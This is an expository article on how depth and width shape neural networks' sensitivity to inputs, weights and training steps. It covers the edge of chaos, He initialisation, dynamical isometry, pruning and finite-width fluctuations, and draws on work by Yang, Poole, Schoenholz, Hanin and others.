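# How depth and width affect neural network sensitivity before and after training, and what Yang and colleagues' scaling limits show

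## What does sensitivity mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a function that passes an input, such as the pixels of an image, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. Engineers make networks more capable largely by widening the layers, adding more of them, or both. A network's size also affects how strongly it responds to a small change in its input, a small change in its weights, and a step of training. These responses are its sensitivities, and one can be huge while another is tiny.

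Greg Yang, a researcher first at Microsoft and later at the AI company xAI, co-wrote much of the theory of how sensitivity depends on size, and "Yang et al." can mean any of four papers. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) describes how networks train as their width grows without limit and proposes a rule for widening them, maximal update parametrisation (µP). *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and copy them to a large one. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives µP using only elementary linear algebra. *Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) covers depth. Other researchers are still building on these results. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) redoes the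 linear algebra for width and depth together, and *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) extends the learning-rate rules to a newer family of training algorithms.

### Layers, features and training steps

Write x for the input and Wₗ for the weight matrix of layer l. A plain network with L layers computes

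h₁ = φ(W₁x), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁), and so on up to the output f(x) = W_L h_(L−1).

Here φ is the nonlinear activation function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vector hₗ holds the features of the input at layer l, one number for each unit in that layer. The width n is the number of units in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of layers.

Before training, the weights are random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. This is random initialisation. Training then needs a loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are wrong. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to all the weights, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

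new W = old W − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to W),

where η is the learning rate. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times, each time on a fresh handful of examples, a batch.

Most deep networks today add one more ingredient. In a residual network, each block computes a correction g and adds it to what came in:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + g(hₗ₋₁).

The path that carries hₗ₋₁ forward unchanged is called a residual or skip connection. Yang, Yu and colleagues explain that these connections were introduced because plain networks fit their training data worse as they grew deeper than a few dozen layers. Skip connections partly fixed this, and transformers, the architecture behind language models, use them throughout. In a residual network, L is the number of blocks.

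### Three kinds of sensitivity

**Sensitivity to the input.** Nudge the input by a small vector δ and the output changes by about J(x)δ, where J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. To turn this matrix into one number, take its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector:

‖A‖ = the maximum of |Av| / |v| over all nonzero vectors v.

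Input sensitivity at the point x is then ‖J(x)‖. It varies from place to place, since a network can be flat around one input and steep around another. The worst case over all pairs of inputs is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number C for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y| for every x and y.

For a differentiable network, C is also the largest value (strictly, the supremum) that ‖J(x)‖ takes anywhere. Computing it exactly is intractable for all but very small networks, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded it from above and below. The largest Jacobian norm over the training examples gives a lower bound. For a plain ReLU network, the product of the layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound. In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs and three classes, the bounds were about 136 and 389, and a search over a million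 points put the real value near 144. The lower bound was close to the real value because the Jacobian norm was largest along the boundary between classes, where training examples also lay.

**Sensitivity to the weights** is the size of the weight gradient, ‖∇_W loss‖. It measures how fast the loss changes when the weights move slightly in the direction that changes it fastest.

**Sensitivity to a training step.** Take one step, feed in the same input again, and compare. The change in the features at layer l is Δhₗ, and the change in the output is Δf. This update sensitivity depends on the learning rate and the training algorithm, which play no part in the other two measures. It also accumulates from layer to layer. Leaving the activation function aside, a layer's output after the step differs from its output before by

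ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh.

The term ΔW h comes from the change in the layer's own weights, W Δh from the change in its input from earlier layers, and ΔW Δh from both changes together.

These quantities can differ even in a network with two weights and no activation function, f(x) = a·b·x. Suppose the loss rises by one for each unit of output, so a gradient step subtracts ηbx from a and ηax from b. In every row below, the initial output is 1.

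| a | b | x | Learning rate η | Input sensitivity | Weight gradient | Δf after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | −1,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.14 | −0.002 |

The network computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 100 and b = 0.01, so no test on inputs could distinguish the two. But a learning rate that barely changes the first network during training can ruin the second. Lowering the learning rate fixes this without changing the second network's weight gradient. With a = b = 10, the network is a hundred times more sensitive to its input than either of the others, yet training hardly changes it.

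Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, point out that one can often rescale weights inside real networks too without changing the output. Rescaling changes the effect of an update of fixed size, but not the effect of an update that is a fixed fraction of the weights, so they prefer to measure updates relative to the weights. Yang and his co-authors mostly use absolute sizes, but the choice makes little difference at the start of training.

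### Depth multiplies

Take a chain of L layers with one unit each, no activation function, and the same weight w in every layer. The output is w^L x, so the input sensitivity is w^L. For L = 50:

- at w = 1.1 it is about 117;
- at w = 0.9 it is about 0.005.

Weights that differ by 0.2 give sensitivities that differ by a factor of more than 20,000. The weight gradient also depends strongly on w, because the derivative with respect to any single weight is w^(L−1) x, or about 107 at w = 1.1 and x = 1.

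The effect of a training step also compounds with depth, so a learning rate that is harmless in a shallow chain can be far too large for a deep one. When w = 1, the chain passes its input through unchanged. If a step then raises every weight by one per cent, the output is multiplied by about 1.64 with 50 layers and by about 145 with 500.

When each layer has a weight matrix instead of a single weight w, the matrix's spectral norm replaces w, but the product of these norms gives only an upper bound on sensitivity. Fifty layers of spectral norm 1.1, with ReLU between them, can multiply a small change in the input by at most 117. They will usually multiply it by much less, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. The single-unit chain has only one direction, so the bound is exact there.

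### Width adds

Each unit in a layer computes a sum of n terms, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ. If each term has size one and a random sign, most of the terms cancel and the size of the sum is typically about √n, which is 100 when n = 10,000. If the signs all agree, the size is n, or 10,000 in this example.

Θ notation describes how a quantity grows, ignoring constant factors. A quantity q(n) is Θ(g(n)), read "scales like g(n)", if there are positive constants c and C such that c·g(n) ≤ q(n) ≤ C·g(n) for all large enough n. The sum with random signs is typically Θ(√n), and the sum with matching signs is Θ(n). Nearly all the intuitive derivations in *Tensor Programs V* rely on this difference.

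The contrast matters because initial weights and training updates fall on opposite sides of it. Initial weights are random and know nothing about the features that arrive, so the products wᵢhᵢ have random signs and their sum grows like √n. An update is different, because the features themselves went into making it. For a step on a single example, the change in a layer's weights is

ΔW = −η g hᵀ,

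where h is the incoming feature vector and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to what the layer puts out. Apply this change to the same features and the result is −η g times (h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²). Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels and the sum grows like n. Other inputs do not give perfect squares, but their features usually overlap with h enough to keep the growth at order n.

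For sums to be of order one at width n = 10,000, initial weights should have a typical size of 1/√n = 0.01, and updates should have a typical size of only 1/n = 0.0001. An update whose entries are a hundred times smaller than the initial weights changes the layer's output by as much as those weights contributed. Yang, Simon and Bernstein use this to settle an old confusion about whether the weights of a wide network move during training. The weights hardly move when measured by entry size, but the initial matrix and the update both have a spectral norm of Θ(1).

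Results about random networks need not hold after training. A choice of initial weight sizes can keep every feature and output at order one at any width, but it relies on terms cancelling, and a single gradient step can add a term in which nothing cancels. The same difference appears across the blocks of a residual network. Yang, Yu and colleagues note that the blocks' initial contributions are independent, so the sum over L blocks grows like √L, while the contributions of their updates are highly correlated, so their sum grows like L.

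Studies disagree about how long updates stay aligned with the incoming features. Yang, Simon and Bernstein checked networks of width 300 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They found that updates were well aligned even for large batches, and that this was similar after training. Kosson and colleagues measured language models over a whole training run. The advantage of updates over weights, which should grow like √n, was there at the start but quickly fell to about one, whatever the width. They attribute this to batches that are large compared with the width, as is normal in practice. Their result should count for more, because language models are where people most want to use these scaling rules. The comparison of √n with n is therefore a good guide to the first steps of training but is unreliable after that.

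### Rules for growing a network

If initial weights and updates need different sizes at different widths, anyone who widens a network must decide how to change its settings. A parametrisation is a rule for how the initial weight sizes, the learning rates and any constant multipliers depend on width and depth. *Tensor Programs V* stresses that such a rule specifies only how these quantities change. For example, it might require the variance of a layer's initial weights to halve when the number of inputs doubles, without fixing the variance at any particular width. Standard parametrisation (SP), the usual practice, scales the initial weights this way and uses one learning rate for all layers.

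The parametrisation rule can determine whether a wider network performs better. In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) started with the same image network, with 64 channels per layer, and widened it under two rules. Its loss on test images rose with width under neural tangent parametrisation (NTP), a rule common in theoretical work, but fell under µP.

The two rules differ in whether training still changes the features when the network is very wide. In this literature, feature learning means that the entries of h are Θ(1) and that training changes them by Θ(1), however wide the network is. Yang, Simon and Bernstein accept that other researchers mean something richer, such as hidden units that come to detect recognisable things, but argue that any reasonable definition requires at least this much change.

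The opposite case is lazy training, a term from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Replace the network with its straight-line approximation around the initial weights w₀,

f(x; w₀) + ∇_w f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

and train that instead. If the real network and the approximation stay close until training stops, the training was lazy. The network has then acted as a linear model in its weights, and in a wide network its features have barely moved. Chizat and colleagues showed that width is not the real cause. Almost any model whose output starts near zero becomes lazy if one multiplies that output by a large enough constant, because tiny movements of the weights are then enough to fit the data. When they pushed standard image networks into this regime, performance dropped.

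A network can learn while its features barely move because many small changes add up in the output. Yang and Hu calculated that in a network with one hidden layer under NTP, a step moves each feature by Θ(1/√n), which is about 0.01 at width 10,000. The output weights on those features are also about 0.01 in size, so each unit changes the output by about 0.0001. The gradient pushes all 10,000 of these changes in the same direction, so together they change the output by about 1.

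## How does depth change outputs and gradients before training?

In a chain of single units, one weight determines whether a signal grows or shrinks. Before training, a wide layer behaves almost as simply, even though it can have millions of random weights. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) showed that a few averages describe what each layer does to its input in a very wide plain network (one without skip connections). The formulas below are exact only at infinite width, and real networks fluctuate around them.

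### The size of the signal

Give every unit a bias, a constant that it adds to its weighted sum, and write

uₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ, hₗ = φ(uₗ).

The entries of uₗ are the pre-activations, the inputs to the activation function. Each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, and each bias from one with mean zero and variance σ_b². Dividing by n keeps the variance of the pre-activations from growing with width, which leaves the constants σ_w² and σ_b² to choose.

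Let qₗ be the average squared entry of uₗ. Each entry is a sum of many independent random terms, so the entries follow a bell curve with variance qₗ. When one squares the sum for the next layer and averages over the weights, the cross terms cancel and only the squares remain:

qₗ₊₁ = σ_w² E[φ(√qₗ z)²] + σ_b².

Here z is a random number from the standard bell curve and E is the average over it. This is the variance map. Poole and colleagues found that for tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1, qₗ settles at a fixed value q\*, often within four layers. A deep tanh network therefore loses information about the input vector's length almost immediately, and any information that survives further is in the vector's direction.

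### The growth of small changes

Now change the pre-activations by a small vector δ. The features change by φ′(u)δ, entry by entry, and the next weight matrix multiplies the result. The cross terms cancel again, so on average each layer multiplies the squared length of the change by

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²].

After L layers the factor is χ^L. In a wide random network, χ does the job that w² does in the single-unit chain.

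Gradients pass through the same matrices in the other direction. If gₗ is the derivative of the loss with respect to uₗ, the chain rule gives gₗ = φ′(uₗ) × (Wₗ₊₁ᵀgₗ₊₁), and the same averaging produces a factor of χ per layer. The squared gradient at layer l is therefore about χ^(L−l) times its value at the output. If χ = 0.9, the squared gradient shrinks to about 10⁻¹¹ of its output value after 240 layers, and the early layers hardly learn, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If χ = 1.1, it grows almost ten-billion-fold over the same distance, and a training step of ordinary size wrecks the network, which is called the exploding gradient problem.

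Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) derived the backward rule in *Deep Information Propagation* by treating the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. To test the rule, they built random networks with 240 layers of 300 units and measured the gradients on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The squared gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates. The rates differed from the predictions mainly near χ = 1, and the researchers attributed this to the networks' finite size.

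### Order, chaos and the edge between them

χ also governs what happens to two different inputs. Let c be the correlation between their pre-activation vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Once both vectors have settled at the length given by q\*, the next layer's correlation is

c′ = (σ_w² E[φ(√q\* z₁) φ(√q\* (c z₁ + √(1−c²) z₂))] + σ_b²) / q\*,

with z₁ and z₂ independent. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. The slope of the map at that point is χ, and for tanh this separates two phases.

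In the ordered phase (χ < 1), inputs converge as they pass through the layers, gradients vanish, and a deep enough network gives nearly the same output for every input. In the chaotic phase (χ > 1), two inputs move apart, however close they start, until their correlation reaches some value below 1, and gradients explode. The outputs stay bounded because tanh is bounded, but a tiny change in the input can produce a nearly unrelated output. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) point out in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* that at infinite width and depth the resulting function is discontinuous everywhere.

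Poole and colleagues found that chaos lets deep random networks compute functions that shallow ones cannot compute efficiently. When they sent a circle of inputs through a chaotic network, the circle's image became more and more tangled, and its curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width. But this helps only if gradient descent can find a useful function.

The boundary χ = 1 is the edge of chaos. For tanh it is a curve in σ_w² and σ_b², since larger weights and larger biases both push more units into the flat parts of the function. Two points on the curve are σ_w² = 1.05 with σ_b² ≈ 0.00002, and σ_w² = 2 with σ_b² ≈ 0.104.

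How far from the edge can a network be and still train? Near c = 1 in the ordered phase, each layer multiplies the gap 1 − c by about χ. The gap therefore shrinks like e^(−l/ξ), where

ξ = −1 / ln χ

is the depth scale. It is 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9, about 100 at χ = 0.99, and infinite at the edge. In the chaotic phase the same reasoning applies around the lower correlation where inputs end up, using the slope of the map there.

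Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with σ_w² between 1 and 4. The networks trained successfully up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is 57 layers at χ = 0.9 and 600 at χ = 0.99. This rule held across datasets, training times and two training algorithms. The factor of six is empirical and has not been derived. At a depth of 6ξ, the difference between two inputs has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400.

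Gradients and correlations both decay in the ordered phase, so either could limit trainable depth. The researchers separated the two effects using dropout, which switches off random units during training. Applying different random masks to two copies of the same input produces different outputs, so c = 1 no longer maps to itself and the depth scale for correlations stays finite. Gradient size can still be stable. Switching off just 1 per cent of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, in line with the correlation scale. To be trainable, a network therefore has to preserve the differences between its inputs as well as keep its gradients stable.

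### ReLU networks and the factor of two

For ReLU the integrals are easy. Half of a symmetric bell curve is positive, so E[φ²] = q/2 and E[φ′²] = 1/2, which gives

qₗ₊₁ = (σ_w²/2) qₗ + σ_b² and χ = σ_w²/2.

Schoenholz and colleagues left ReLU out of their theory because q need not settle at a finite value. Hayou and colleagues analyzed ReLU and found that its edge of chaos is a single point, σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, where q keeps its first-layer value at every depth.

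He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, had already arrived at the same setting by requiring only that signals keep their size from layer to layer. ReLU discards half of the squared signal, so the weights need twice the variance. Zero biases and weights with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, are now called He initialisation. The same calculation for gradients in the backward pass gives 2 divided by the number of outputs. He and colleagues argue that either choice works when the widths differ, because the mismatches mostly cancel across layers and leave one harmless factor for the whole network.

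LeCun initialisation uses variance 1/n, or σ_w² = 1. This suits a linear network, but with ReLU it halves the squared signal at every layer. After 50 layers, the squared signal is 2⁻⁵⁰ of its original size, or about 10⁻¹⁵, so a typical feature is roughly 30 million times smaller than at the start.

Vanishing gradients also affect training differently in ReLU and tanh networks. A weight's gradient is the backward signal multiplied by the incoming feature. In a tanh network the features keep a steady size, so vanishing gradients mainly hurt the early layers. In a ReLU network without biases, the squared size of the backward signal at layer l is proportional to χ^(L−l), and that of the incoming features is proportional to χ^(l−1). Their product is proportional to χ^(L−1) in every layer, so with LeCun initialisation all the layers of a deep network stall together.

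He and colleagues compared variances of 1/n and 2/n on image networks (they call the 1/n version Xavier initialisation, after an earlier derivation for linear units). By the formula, 1/n makes signals about 2,000 times too small at 22 layers and about 33,000 times too small at 30. The 22-layer network trained with either variance, though its error began to fall sooner with 2/n. The 30-layer network trained with 2/n but stalled completely with 1/n, and all of its gradients were vanishing. The choice hardly affected the accuracy of a 14-layer network, which had an error of 33.82 per cent with one variance and 33.90 per cent with the other.

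Both variances count as standard parametrisation, since they differ only by a constant factor, but depth raises that factor to the power L.

### Why inputs still merge at the edge

At χ = 1, an infinitesimal change to the input keeps its average size through any number of layers. One might expect two distinct inputs to keep their distance too, but they don't. For ReLU without biases the correlation map works out as

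c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

Its slope at c = 1 is exactly 1, but everywhere below that point c′ is larger than c. Starting from two inputs at right angles, the angle between them falls to about 29 degrees after 10 layers, 9 degrees after 50 and 5 degrees after 100. Close to c = 1, a gap ε = 1 − c loses about (2√2/3π) ε^(3/2) per layer. Solving for ε gives the rate that Hayou and colleagues proved:

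1 − c ≈ 9π² / (2l²).

In a ReLU network at critical initialization, the angle between two inputs' hidden representations shrinks like 3π/l with depth l, much more slowly than the exponential decay of the ordered phase. The gap between their correlation and 1 therefore shrinks like 1/l². For smooth activation functions such as tanh, this gap shrinks even more slowly, like 1/l.

ReLU shrinks large differences between inputs proportionally more than small ones, because large differences more often change the sign of a unit's pre-activation. Let a and b be one unit's pre-activations for two inputs. ReLU keeps their difference if both are positive and erases it if both are negative. These cases are equally likely, so half of the squared difference survives on average, and the factor of 2 in He initialisation makes up for the lost half. If a and b have opposite signs, ReLU sets the negative one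 to zero, and less than half of the squared difference survives on average. An infinitesimal change in the input almost never changes a pre-activation's sign, but two inputs at an angle θ produce opposite signs in a fraction θ/π of the units, so every layer removes a little of the difference between them.

The formula for c′ does not contain σ_w², so in a ReLU network without biases, the angle between two inputs shrinks at the same rate whatever the size of the weights. Above σ_w² = 2, the distance between the two vectors can grow, but their lengths grow faster, so the angle still shrinks. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, conclude that correlation does not distinguish order from chaos in a ReLU network, and they define the phases by whether gradients vanish or explode.

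They also point out that if a deep network merges all inputs into nearly the same direction, it will assign nearly all of them to the same class before training. After 50 ReLU layers at the edge, the correlation between inputs is 0.988. At that value, their theory predicts that about 85 per cent of random two-class networks put more than 95 per cent of unstructured inputs in one class. The best setting for training therefore starts out heavily biased. In their experiments, networks lost this bias early in training.

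### Keeping every direction

χ is an average over directions, and an average can hide a lot. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them is the spectral norm. For the Jacobian of a random network, the mean squared singular value is χ^L. At the edge of chaos this equals 1, but a few directions may still grow a great deal while most shrink almost to nothing.

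Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that all the singular values are close to 1, so that no direction fades or blows up. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, worked out the whole distribution of singular values for infinitely wide networks with layers of equal width. They compared Gaussian weights, drawn independently from a bell curve, with random orthogonal weights, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length (apart from one overall scale factor). Their activation functions included hard tanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 alone and clips the rest. Their formulas give these values for 50 layers, all at χ = 1:

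| Activation function | Initial weights | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | Orthogonal | 1 |
| None (linear) | Gaussian | 11.7 |
| ReLU | Orthogonal | 11.6 |
| ReLU | Gaussian | 16.5 |
| Hard tanh, 98% of units unclipped | Orthogonal | 1.7 |
| Hard tanh, 98% of units unclipped | Gaussian | 11.8 |

With ReLU and Gaussian weights, the square of the largest singular value grows like 2eL, where e ≈ 2.718, so input sensitivity at He initialisation grows like √L. (The paper's discussion describes the singular value itself as growing linearly, but the formula is for its square.) Growth of √L is far slower than the product of the layers' spectral norms would suggest. Each weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the product over 50 layers is about 4 × 10²².

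ReLU networks cannot reach isometry even with orthogonal weights, because ReLU switches off half the units whatever the size of the weights. Hard tanh networks with orthogonal weights can reach it by becoming nearly linear. Moving along the edge of chaos towards smaller weights and biases leaves fewer units clipped, and if the clipped fraction is about 1/L, the singular values stay bounded up to depth L. Ordinary tanh behaves similarly. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, later found a variety of activation functions for which the distribution of singular values stays concentrated around 1 even as depth goes to infinity.

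Isometry made a large difference to training in the 2017 experiments. Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10, all at χ = 1, and tuned the learning rate for each. Orthogonal tanh networks with σ_w² = 1.05 learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks under all four training algorithms. Replacing Gaussian weights with orthogonal ones helped greatly in the nearly linear tanh network but made little difference with ReLU or with tanh at σ_w² = 2, as the theory predicts. This probably explains why earlier researchers had mixed results when they tried orthogonal weights in nonlinear networks without adjusting anything else.

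However, the networks that learned fastest and reached the best test accuracy started slightly away from the perfectly linear limit, so more isometry at the start was not always better. These networks also stayed closest to isometry later in training. Image networks pose a practical problem because they mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), a survey of training methods, notes that it is not obvious how to make a convolution orthogonal.

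### Missing and correlated weights

All these results assume a full set of independent weights. But engineers often prune networks, deleting weights to save memory and computation, and some initialisation methods produce correlated weights. In *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025) asked when the Jacobian of a ReLU network with pruned or correlated weights has the same spectral norm as with ordinary He initialisation.

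Deleting a random fraction s of the weights multiplies χ by 1 − s. Pruning half the weights of a He-initialised network therefore has the same effect on signal size as switching to LeCun initialisation, and almost no signal remains after 50 layers. Multiplying the surviving weights by 1/√(1 − s) brings χ back to 1.

The correct scaling factor depends on which weights are removed. If the smallest half are deleted instead of a random half, the remaining weights carry about 93 per cent of the original variance, so they need to be scaled up by only 4 per cent. Multiplying them by √2, the correct factor for random pruning, would make χ about 1.86, and the signal would explode. Dadoun and colleagues saw this kind of failure in simulations when they used the random-pruning factor after deleting small weights.

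Their proof for random pruning requires the surviving fraction to be much larger than (ln n)⁹/n. That quantity drops below 1 only at widths above about 10¹³, so the theorem as stated covers no network anyone could build. They expect the true threshold to be much lower, and their simulations are better evidence than the theorem. At width 256, rescaling worked until pruning reached about 99 per cent. Rescaling restores only the norm of an ordinary Gaussian network and does not produce isometry. *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger* (2024) aims for isometry in sparse networks by using orthogonal initialisation.

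Dadoun and colleagues proved that correlations between weights do not affect the norm if the correlation between any two weights in a layer is much smaller than n^(−3/2)/ln n, where n is the width. At width 256, this threshold is about 0.00004. In simulations at that width, a correlation of 0.00006 made little difference up to about 40 layers, but stronger correlations changed the norm. The theorem holds the depth fixed while the width goes to infinity, so it does not cover networks whose depth is comparable to their width.

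Deliberately correlating the initial weights can also be useful. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021) proposes negatively correlated weights to counter the tendency of ReLU networks to map different inputs to similar outputs.

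## What does width change before training?

The formulas for χ describe infinitely wide networks, in which every random draw of the weights gives the same result. At finite width, two networks with the same settings but different random weights can differ greatly in sensitivity. Width changes how far individual networks stray from the average sensitivity, but it doesn't change the average itself if the weight variance is proportional to 1/n. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, proved that for ReLU networks at He initialisation, the mean square of each entry of the input-output Jacobian is exactly 1 divided by the number of inputs, at every depth and width.

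### The random factor in each layer

Take a He-initialised ReLU network with n units in every layer, and send a small change of length 1 into one of the layers. Each unit's weighted sum changes by √(2/n) z, where z comes from the standard bell curve. ReLU passes this on if the unit is active and blocks it otherwise, so the squared length of the outgoing change is

(2/n) × (a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + aₙzₙ²),

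where each a is 1 or 0 with equal probability.

Although a unit's a and z depend on the same weights, a and z² are independent, because reversing the signs of all the unit's weights switches it between active and inactive without changing z². Hanin and Nica used this symmetry in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to show that independent coin flips can replace the on/off states of all the units.

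The averages of z² and z⁴ are 1 and 3, so each term az² has mean 1/2 and variance 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. The whole expression therefore has mean 1 and variance

(4/n²) × n × (5/4) = 5/n.

After L layers, the squared length is a product of L such factors, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm of a factor close to 1 has a variance of about 5/n and a mean of about −5/(2n). The mean is negative because a logarithm falls more for a loss than it rises for an equal gain. The sum therefore roughly follows a bell curve with variance β = 5L/n and mean −β/2, which makes the squared length roughly log-normal, with mean 1 and median e^(−β/2).

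With 50 layers, the squared length of the change behaves like this:

| Width n | β | Median | Range of the middle 90% of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.02 to 3.9 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.24 to 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.68 to 1.4 |

At width 100, the mean sensitivity doesn't represent a typical network. Nearly four in five networks fall below it, and a few very sensitive ones keep it at 1. Raising the weight variance slightly would bring the median back to 1, but it would multiply every network's sensitivity by the same factor, so the relative spread would stay the same.

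Hanin and Nica proved the log-normal law for weights drawn from any symmetric distribution that has the right variance, has finite moments, and gives no single value positive probability. The shape of the distribution affects β only through a small term from the first layer. Their bound on the error is weak, shrinking only like n^(−1/5) when depth and width grow in proportion.

Their result also shows why the order of the two limits matters. If the depth is fixed and the width goes to infinity, β goes to zero and every network preserves the length of the change. If the width is fixed and the depth goes to infinity, β grows without bound and the median goes to zero, although the mean stays at 1. With 1,000 layers of width 100, the median is about 10⁻¹¹. Gradients would vanish in almost every such network, even though χ is exactly 1. Capturing the fluctuations requires a joint limit, in which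 depth and width grow together with L/n fixed.

### Gradients and uneven widths

If the layers have different widths, the sum of their reciprocals replaces L/n:

β = 5 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_L).

Narrow layers dominate this sum. One layer of 5 units adds as much to β as 20 layers of 100 units. For a fixed depth and total number of units, the sum is smallest when all layers have the same width, so Hanin recommends equal widths.

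Backward signals pass through the same matrices, so gradients fluctuate in the same way. Hanin considered two ways this could slow training. If gradient sizes vary from one random draw of the weights to the next, no learning rate chosen in advance suits every draw. If they vary within one network, no single learning rate suits all of its weights. He measured both kinds of variation using the entries of the Jacobian and proved that both measures grow exponentially with the sum of reciprocal widths.

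The second measure is less informative than it looks because it is an average over random draws, and a few networks with large gradients everywhere can raise it. In a network with one output, the derivatives with respect to the different inputs all come from one bell curve at any depth, so they are no more uneven in a deep network than in a shallow one.

Gradients do become uneven between layers, however. At infinite width, every layer of a ReLU network without biases has a weight gradient of the same size. At a finite width n, the moments derived in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) imply that the logarithm of the ratio between two layers' squared gradients has a variance of about 8/n for each layer that separates them. With 50 layers of width 100, the first and last layers' gradients typically differ by a factor of two or three, which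 is inconvenient but not severe.

Hanin reprints an experiment he did with David Rolnick that supports the link to training. They trained ReLU networks of many shapes on handwritten digits, 100 times each, and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 20 per cent accuracy, twice what guessing would give. The sum of reciprocal widths was a good predictor of this number. The experiment covers only the very start of training, and it cannot show whether gradients caused the delay, because fluctuations in the sizes of the features depend on the same sum.

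Hanin's theorems cover ReLU networks with independent weights and one fixed input at a time. In *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, Hanin (2022) later treated a much wider class of activation functions and found that L/n acts as an effective depth, which sets both the fluctuations of single units and the correlations between units. The corrections to the infinite-width theory can be written in powers of 1/n, but the term in 1/nᵏ often grows like Lᵏ, so the corrections matter even in a wide network if it is deep enough. He also proved that a simplified version of the exploding and vanishing gradient problem occurs if and only if L/n is large. In *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, Li, Nica and Roy (2021) extended the joint limit to residual networks.

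### Sensitivity to the weights

The ratio L/n also affects how much a network's sensitivity to its weights varies between draws. For a network with one output, let Θ(x, y) be the dot product of two gradients: the gradient of f(x) with respect to all the weights and biases, and that of f(y). This is the neural tangent kernel. Θ(x, x) is the squared size of the output's weight gradient at x. To first order, a gradient step on the example y changes the output at x by

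−η Θ(x, y) × (derivative of the loss with respect to f(y)).

At infinite width and fixed depth, Θ is the same for every random draw. Seleznova and Kutyniok asked how much it varies when depth and width grow together. They measured this by the average of Θ(x, x)² divided by the square of the average of Θ(x, x), which equals 1 if every draw gives the same value. For ReLU networks whose biases start at zero but can be trained, their formulas give these values:

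| L/n | Ordered phase | Boundary (as many inputs as hidden units per layer) | Chaotic phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 23 | 56 |

On the boundary and in the chaotic phase, the variability grows exponentially with L/n, roughly as e^(5L/n). Simulations of 500 random networks per setting, at widths of 100, 200 and 500, agreed well with the formulas. There was also some variability in the ordered phase at finite width, especially near the boundary.

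The ordered phase looks the most reliable, but this is because nearly all of the kernel Θ(x, x) comes from the biases of the last few layers, so fluctuations have few layers in which to build up. With equal widths and an input of length 1, the kernel is the sum of a weight part that averages L χ^(L−1) and a bias part that averages 1 + χ + χ² + … + χ^(L−1). At χ = 0.9 and L = 50, these are about 0.3 and 10.

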